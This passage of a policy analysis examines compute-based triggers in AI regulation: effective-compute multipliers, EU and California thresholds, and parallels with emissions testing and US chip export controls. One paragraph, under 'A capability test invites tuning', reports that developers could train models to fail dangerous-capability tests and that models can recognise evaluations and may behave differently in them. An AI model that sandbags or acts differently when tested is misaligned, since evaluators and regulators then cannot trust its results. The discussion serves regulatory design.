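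Distillation more permanently weakens the link between a model's ability and its training FLOP count. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's performance with 3 per cent of the training computation. Epoch reports that distillation is now standard practice at the leading companies because small models are cheaper and faster to run.

Training compute excludes the computation a model performs when it is used. A model that uses 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10¹⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁶ if the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens. The reasoning may make the answer much better, but it doesn't change the model's legal status under a training-compute trigger. Customers can also give a model new abilities by connecting it to a web browser or a programming environment, for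 example through Anthropic's Claude Code.

### How effective compute works

Effective compute tries to restore the link between the count and ability:

effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is the number of FLOP that the methods of a reference date would have needed to match one FLOP today. A developer can estimate it by training one series of increasingly large models with the old methods and another with the new ones. The developer then compares how many FLOP each series needs to reach the same error in predicting text. If the old methods need 8 × 10²² FLOP and the new ones need 2 × 10²², the multiplier is 4.

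Researchers without access to a company's methods have to infer the multiplier from published models. They fit a statistical model in which performance depends on training compute and release date, and treat the improvement over time at constant compute as algorithmic progress. They then compound the average yearly rate to get the multiplier.

Small differences in the yearly rate become very large. The table shows the effect on a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the reference date:

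| Yearly progress | Multiplier after two years | Effective compute of the run | Raw FLOP needed to count as 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | 36 | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16× | 256 | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The highest result is 28 times the lowest, while the Commission's margin for the raw count is 30 per cent. The choice of rate would also determine which companies the law covers. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, trained with 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer trained it two years after the reference date, its effective compute would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the lowest rate, 1.3 × 10²⁵ at the middle rate and 9.5 × 10²⁵ at the highest. The two higher figures exceed the European threshold.

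### Why estimates of progress differ

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold progress a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. Over two years, this uncertainty alone puts the run in the table between 6.6 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the American threshold.

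Later estimates mostly use scores on tests of ability, which also capture improvements from reinforcement learning and better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch, combines many tests into one scale and finds faster progress than the 2024 paper, roughly in line with the sixfold row. Aaron Scher's 2025 essay, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gives a higher estimate, and the sixteenfold row lies between the two.

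Scher measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing ability falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of the model they want to match, and their totals do not include the computation used to train that model. A catch-up rate therefore reflects both better algorithms and computation done by someone else. The rate is useful for predicting when a dangerous ability will take little computation to reproduce, but it would exaggerate the effective compute of a frontier model that was not trained on another model's outputs.

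A more basic objection is that there may be no single multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations in small experiments and found that they explained only a small part of the progress reported in the 2024 paper. Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as models grow, above all the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the average suggests, and the multiplier depends on which older method is used for comparison. If so, applying an industry-wide rate to the 1.7 billion parameter model would greatly overstate what its developer had achieved.

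A regulator would also have to decide whether to give each developer its own multiplier. If every model trained in the same year gets the same multiplier, effective compute is only a raw threshold that falls on a schedule, and it does not distinguish efficient developers from wasteful ones. Individual multipliers could, but each developer would have to disclose its most valuable trade secrets or calculate its own multiplier. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute yet. That advice still looks right, because newer estimates have widened the range of possible multipliers.

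### Should the threshold rise or fall?

A trigger based on effective compute would lower the raw FLOP threshold every year. However, MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that independent experts who helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models urged the Commission to raise the threshold.

The two proposals serve different aims. A threshold meant to cover any model above a certain level of ability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover the most advanced models of the day has to rise as companies build larger ones. The AI Act has the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission says this is not a fixed level.

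Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Heim, recommend this approach in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would use training computation to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of ability, which becomes harder as algorithms improve. The metric could then be less precise, since the regulator would only have to know roughly which models used the most computation. A small office could also examine that number of models.

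But a model that was dangerous when it was among the top 20 does not become harmless when 20 larger ones appear. Defences may have improved by then, and researchers will know more about the model, but it will also be cheaper and more widely available. California's legislators acknowledged in their law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed. A rising threshold is reasonable for finding new risks, but a regulator that adopts one needs another way to address old risks as the models that pose them become cheaper.

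### A first filter

Heim and Koessler defend the raw FLOP count as a first filter and would let later evaluations determine which safety measures a developer must take. In an earlier article, *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim also argued that the count rises with cost and so spares small companies. If an H100 chip costs $1.80 an hour, a price he calls optimistic, and runs at half its rated speed, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $10 million and 10²⁶ about $100 million. These figures exclude salaries and experiments, so few start-ups or universities would cross either threshold by accident.

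Much has changed since 2024, and Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but still consider training compute the best measure available before a model is deployed. Epoch likewise expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where spending on compute is highest. For a filter, occasional ranking errors matter less than how often a seriously dangerous model falls far below the threshold. Distillation is the main threat because it can produce quite capable models far below the threshold.

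### The case against fixed thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer. She argues that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can know where to set a threshold. She also says that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. When she wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold, while models far below it already produced toxic text and leaked private data.

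Hooker's evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones, such as the 8 billion parameter Llama 3, which outperforms the 180 billion parameter Falcon. But training computation depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six, Falcon used about 5 times as much computation, although it had 22 times as many parameters. The example still supports her argument, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

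She also objected that the laws did not say how to count FLOP, which left loopholes. The Commission's guidelines have since resolved much of this for Europe, but their exceptions for teacher and reward models leave two large loopholes. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that FLOP thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on the technique a company uses, and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

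Hooker proposes a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures. If the threshold were the 90th percentile and developers released 200 models, the law would cover 20. The threshold would move without a new decision by the legislature. But a developer could not be sure whether the law covered its model until the year ended, and the release of many small models would lower the threshold without making any model more dangerous. An index would be harder to game than a single number, but someone would have to choose the weights, and any measure based on testing would come too late to protect a model during training.

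### Thresholds closer to risk

Some researchers would tie the heavier duties to what a model can do or how much harm it might cause. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, from *risk thresholds*, which state how much additional harm is acceptable. They consider risk thresholds more principled but too hard to evaluate reliably, so they recommend using them to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

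California's law already works partly like this. It uses a FLOP count and a revenue test to identify large developers, which must define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assess their models against them and publish a summary of the results. The state doesn't set the capability thresholds, so a company can choose lenient ones. But the company must follow its published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does.

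## What the vehicle and emissions cases imply for compute triggers

Compute triggers are too new to show how developers respond to them over time. The European duties began in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Vehicle and emissions regulation has a much longer record, but its lessons apply to AI models only to the extent that the cases are similar. The record suggests five inferences, some much stronger than others.

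### A count stays checkable while its meaning drifts

The RAC formula gave a set of cylinders the same rating in 1910 and 1939, although by 1939 the better engines produced three to four times their rated horsepower. Training compute has a similar problem. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, and auditors can review the total afterwards, as Epoch AI points out, but models trained with the same number of FLOP keep getting more capable. Engines took about thirty years to improve by a factor of three or four, while AI training takes little more than a year at the lower estimates of algorithmic progress.

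Training compute is harder to check than an engine's bore, which any mechanic could measure by opening the engine. Nobody can recover the training FLOP from a finished model. An outsider can count a published model's parameters but not its training tokens, and the usual estimate requires both. A regulator therefore depends on the developer's logs or a cloud company's records. In this respect, training FLOP are more like the self-declared engine speed in France's 1913 formula.

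### Adjusting the count moves the dispute into the factor

Raising the credit for a power plant's steam from 50 to 75 per cent cut its official emission rate by 18 per cent without changing its actual emissions. American states went to court over the factor that rated an electric car at 328 mpg. Under an effective-compute trigger, a similar factor would decide which companies have duties, so companies would have strong reason to contest it.

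The 100-year global warming potential is the best counterexample. The metric has lasted for three decades despite its arbitrary time horizon, partly because every country uses the same published values. An industry-wide compute multiplier might last for the same reason, but it would need updating far more often. Methane's value rose by only about a third over those three decades, while a compute multiplier would rise by that much roughly every three months with threefold progress a year. A year's delay in adopting a new value would leave the multiplier at a third of its correct level.

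Giving each developer its own multiplier would avoid applying an average to unusual models, but the HFC-23 case suggests that developers might manipulate it. Factories that could influence the waste rate used to calculate their credits mostly held it at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. A developer would want a low multiplier and would run the experiments used to set it.

### A capability test invites tuning

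The gap between official and road CO2 emissions grew from 8 to 39 per cent under Europe's old laboratory test, and Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise when they were being tested. If an AI developer's duties depended on a test of, for example, knowledge useful for biological weapons, the developer could train its model to fail the relevant questions. Someone else might later restore the skill with a little fine-tuning. Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use well above chance, though less accurately than people. A model might therefore behave differently in a test even if no engineer intended it to, and a ban modelled on the defeat device rules might not cover that.

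Developers have a reason not to hide what their models can do, because they sell capability. A low CO2 figure pleased a carmaker's customers, whereas a model that seems poor at biology loses customers in drug research. Evaluators can also write new questions for each test, while the old driving cycle followed the same speeds for years. These safeguards work best for general ability. They offer less protection when testing for narrow, dangerous skills that few paying customers want, and these skills matter most for capability thresholds.

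### Following the leading models needs a referee

Japan's Top Runner programme keeps its targets current by basing them on the best products on sale. Van der Geest proposes something similar for AI, in which regulators would compare new models with the best current ones, using separate thresholds for different kinds of model.

But regulators have to decide which products count toward a benchmark. Japanese officials left hybrids out of theirs, and an AI regulator would have to decide whether to include models that a company uses only internally, and which tests to rank models by. Regulators that set separate thresholds for different kinds of model also have to define each kind. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which gave developers a reason to mix in other data.

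Top Runner is also an imperfect precedent because it puts pressure on the manufacturers that lag behind, whereas a relative AI threshold would put duties on the leaders and exempt everyone else. If the law covered the top 20 models, the developer of the twentieth would benefit from making its model appear to rank twenty-first. Top Runner's officials could look up each car's fuel economy in official test results. Whoever ranked AI models would need data at least as good, and would have to get it from companies that want to rank lower.

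### Changing the metric midway rewards whoever holds the data

When Europe changed its CO2 test, carmakers declared values for the conversion year that averaged 4.8 per cent above the measured ones, which would have loosened their later targets. A switch from raw to effective compute would similarly depend on data that developers control, mainly private experiments comparing old training methods with new ones. If a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are four times as efficient as those of the reference date, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it reports that they are only three times as efficient, its reported effective compute is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below a threshold of 10²⁶.

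The comparison exaggerates the danger in one way. Europe calculated its later targets from the conversion-year figures, whereas an AI trigger is an absolute number that does not depend on a developer's past totals. Most of the risk comes from multipliers that each developer estimates for itself, and much less comes from changing the metric.

The Commission's remedy for cars, making manufacturers report measured as well as declared values, would be useful in either case. Legislators interested in effective compute could start collecting parameter counts, token counts and FLOP now, before developers gain anything by distorting them.

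### Where the analogy is weak

**Size of the incentive.** The gas guzzler tax adds at least $1,000 to the cost of every affected car, while a compute trigger for scrutiny imposes one set of duties per model, however many people use it. Developers have more reason to avoid a low threshold than a high one, because the same duties add proportionally more to the cost of a smaller training run. At the chip prices Heim assumed in 2024, duties costing a hypothetical $2 million would add a fifth to the computing bill of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, but only 2 per cent to that of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

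A compute trigger covers perhaps tens of models from a few companies, so a small office could read every file and question the engineers. No car regulator could do that for millions of vehicles. But having so few models also makes gaming harder to detect. Sallee and Slemrod used 1,221 ratings to show that carmakers' ratings bunched at the steps of the gas guzzler tax. If two models out of thirty fall just below 10²⁵ FLOP, no statistical test can show whether their developers aimed for that.

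Large cuts in training compute reduce a model's capability, but small ones have little effect. Trimming a run from 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would bring it under a 10²⁵ trigger by removing about 6 per cent of the compute, and would hardly change the model. Carmakers could similarly use low-friction oil and underbody panels to gain a tenth of an mpg. Compute therefore looks less resistant to gaming than its defenders suggest.

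An AI regulator could not calculate how badly its metric was failing, which is probably the most serious difference from the vehicle cases. Researchers could measure the gap between official CO2 figures and actual emissions because drivers buy fuel in litres and portable instruments record emissions in grams. AI harm has no such unit, and the catastrophes that legislators fear most may never have happened. The incident reports that California and New York require are the nearest substitute, but they arrive after something has gone wrong.

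AI developers can keep their methods secret more easily than carmakers can. A carmaker can buy a rival's car and take it apart. Japanese officials could estimate that a new type of transmission would improve fuel economy by 7 per cent because engineers understood the technology. Customers who pay for access to an AI model, by contrast, learn very little about how its developer trained it.

**Pace.** A new Top Runner standard takes about a year and a half to go from proposal to law. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would drop to about a fifth over that period. If it fell sixfold each year, it would drop to about a fifteenth. The mix of training methods also changes. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for the main training run.

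### American export limits on chips

The nearest precedent from computing is the American limit on exports of advanced chips to China. Its main metric is *total processing performance* (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992.

| Date | Main change |
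|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more |
| October 2023 | Drops the data-exchange criterion and adds one for performance density |
| December 2024 | Adds controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for China below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s |
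| November 2026 | Adds a limit on the computing power that data centres provide remotely |

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both criteria, so Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 whose data-exchange speed it had cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. Export Compliance Daily lists the H800 as another chip Nvidia developed to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) concluded that some chips outside the limits were "nearly comparable" in their capability for training AI models. The agency then removed the data-exchange criterion (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023).

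*Performance density* is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops companies from avoiding the TPP threshold by replacing one large chip with several small ones. Cutting the 826 square millimetre A100 in half would give two chips with a TPP of 2,496 each, below the 4,800 threshold. But their density would still be about 6.0, so the 2023 rule would restrict them anyway, because it also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that chips on the same circuit board count together, so combining weak chips on one board does not avoid the rule either.

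Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just outside the new limits. The H20 had faster memory than the much more powerful H100. Faster memory helps when a model is answering questions, but TPP does not measure it. Later rules addressed memory, starting with the December 2024 controls described in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

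The January 2026 rule relaxed the policy towards China, but it also made designing chips to the limit much harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that the chip already have been on sale in the United States and that shipments to China and Macau not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent laboratory must also test samples that it selects itself. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* concludes that these conditions effectively rule out chips made only for China. The limits seem to follow existing products, as Japan's 280 PS cap did. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900.

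Companies could still rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 chips. Running at half their rated speed, those chips would take most of a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting capacity between sites.

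Officials changed the metric four times in just over four years, at least twice after a manufacturer had designed chips to fit the old one. An export ban can shut a company out of a whole market, so companies will probably put less effort into avoiding a reporting duty. The rules on circuit boards and linked data centres still suggest a correction for compute triggers, because they add up parts that work together, whereas Europe's guidelines leave the compute used to train a teacher model out of the student model's total.

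### Designation below the threshold

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, compute, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *Recital 111* calls for these criteria to be assessed together.

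This lets the regulator cover distilled models and models designed to stay below the compute threshold. However, a developer cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model, and evidence such as test results and user numbers tends to arrive late.

### One model under four triggers

Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 24 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds 1.8 × 10²⁴, for a total of 9 × 10²⁴. Some of the training data came from a larger model. The developer finishes the model two years after the reference date for effective compute, and within months of release it has 15,000 business users in the EU. All four designs in the table start from a threshold of 10²⁵, and the scheduled revision cuts that threshold to a third each year.

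| | Fixed raw FLOP | Raw FLOP with scheduled revision | Effective compute set by statute | Raw FLOP with designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone know it before the model exists? | Yes, from the training plan | Yes, if the schedule is public | Only with an agreed multiplier | The count, but not the designation |
| Who measures it? | Developer, with cloud records as a check | Developer, with cloud records as a check | Developer counts; developer or agency estimates the multiplier | Developer counts; Commission assesses |
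| How fast does its meaning drift? | Threefold a year or more | As fast, but each revision corrects some of it | Slowly if the multiplier is right | The count drifts; designation can compensate |
| What does it cost to game? | Little near the line or with distillation | Little near the line or with distillation | Little if developers set their own multiplier | More, since a low count gives no guarantee |
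| Who may change it? | Legislature | Legislature or agency, on fixed dates | Whoever sets the multiplier | Commission, including for a single model |
| Does it cover the invented model? | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the Commission acts |

The model falls 10 per cent below the fixed threshold, a gap smaller than the 30 per cent error that the Commission accepts in estimates. After two cuts, the revised threshold is 1.1 × 10²⁴, and the model's compute is eight times that. If the schedule instead tripled the threshold every year to follow the largest models, the threshold would be 9 × 10²⁵, far above the model's compute. The result therefore depends on whether the schedule follows a fixed level of ability or the largest current models.

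With threefold yearly progress, the model's effective compute is 8.1 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶, as in California, the law would cover the model only if methods had improved by a factor of more than about 3.3 a year. Published estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so the choice of estimate would decide whether the law covered the model.

The Commission could designate the model whatever the rate of progress, and the model's 15,000 business users would be evidence for doing so. Designation is the most promising of the four designs, but only if the Commission notices the model in time. If the developer has already published the parameters for anyone to download, the Commission cannot recall the copies by designating the model.

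The chip rules offer a way to make it more likely that the Commission learns of such a model before its release. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to notify it before sending China certain chips just below the main limit, and gave itself 25 days to review each notice. A similar duty to notify the Commission of AI models above, say, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have alerted it to this model in time. Many developers of smaller general-purpose models must already document their training compute and provide it on request, but the Commission can request it only if it knows which developers to ask.
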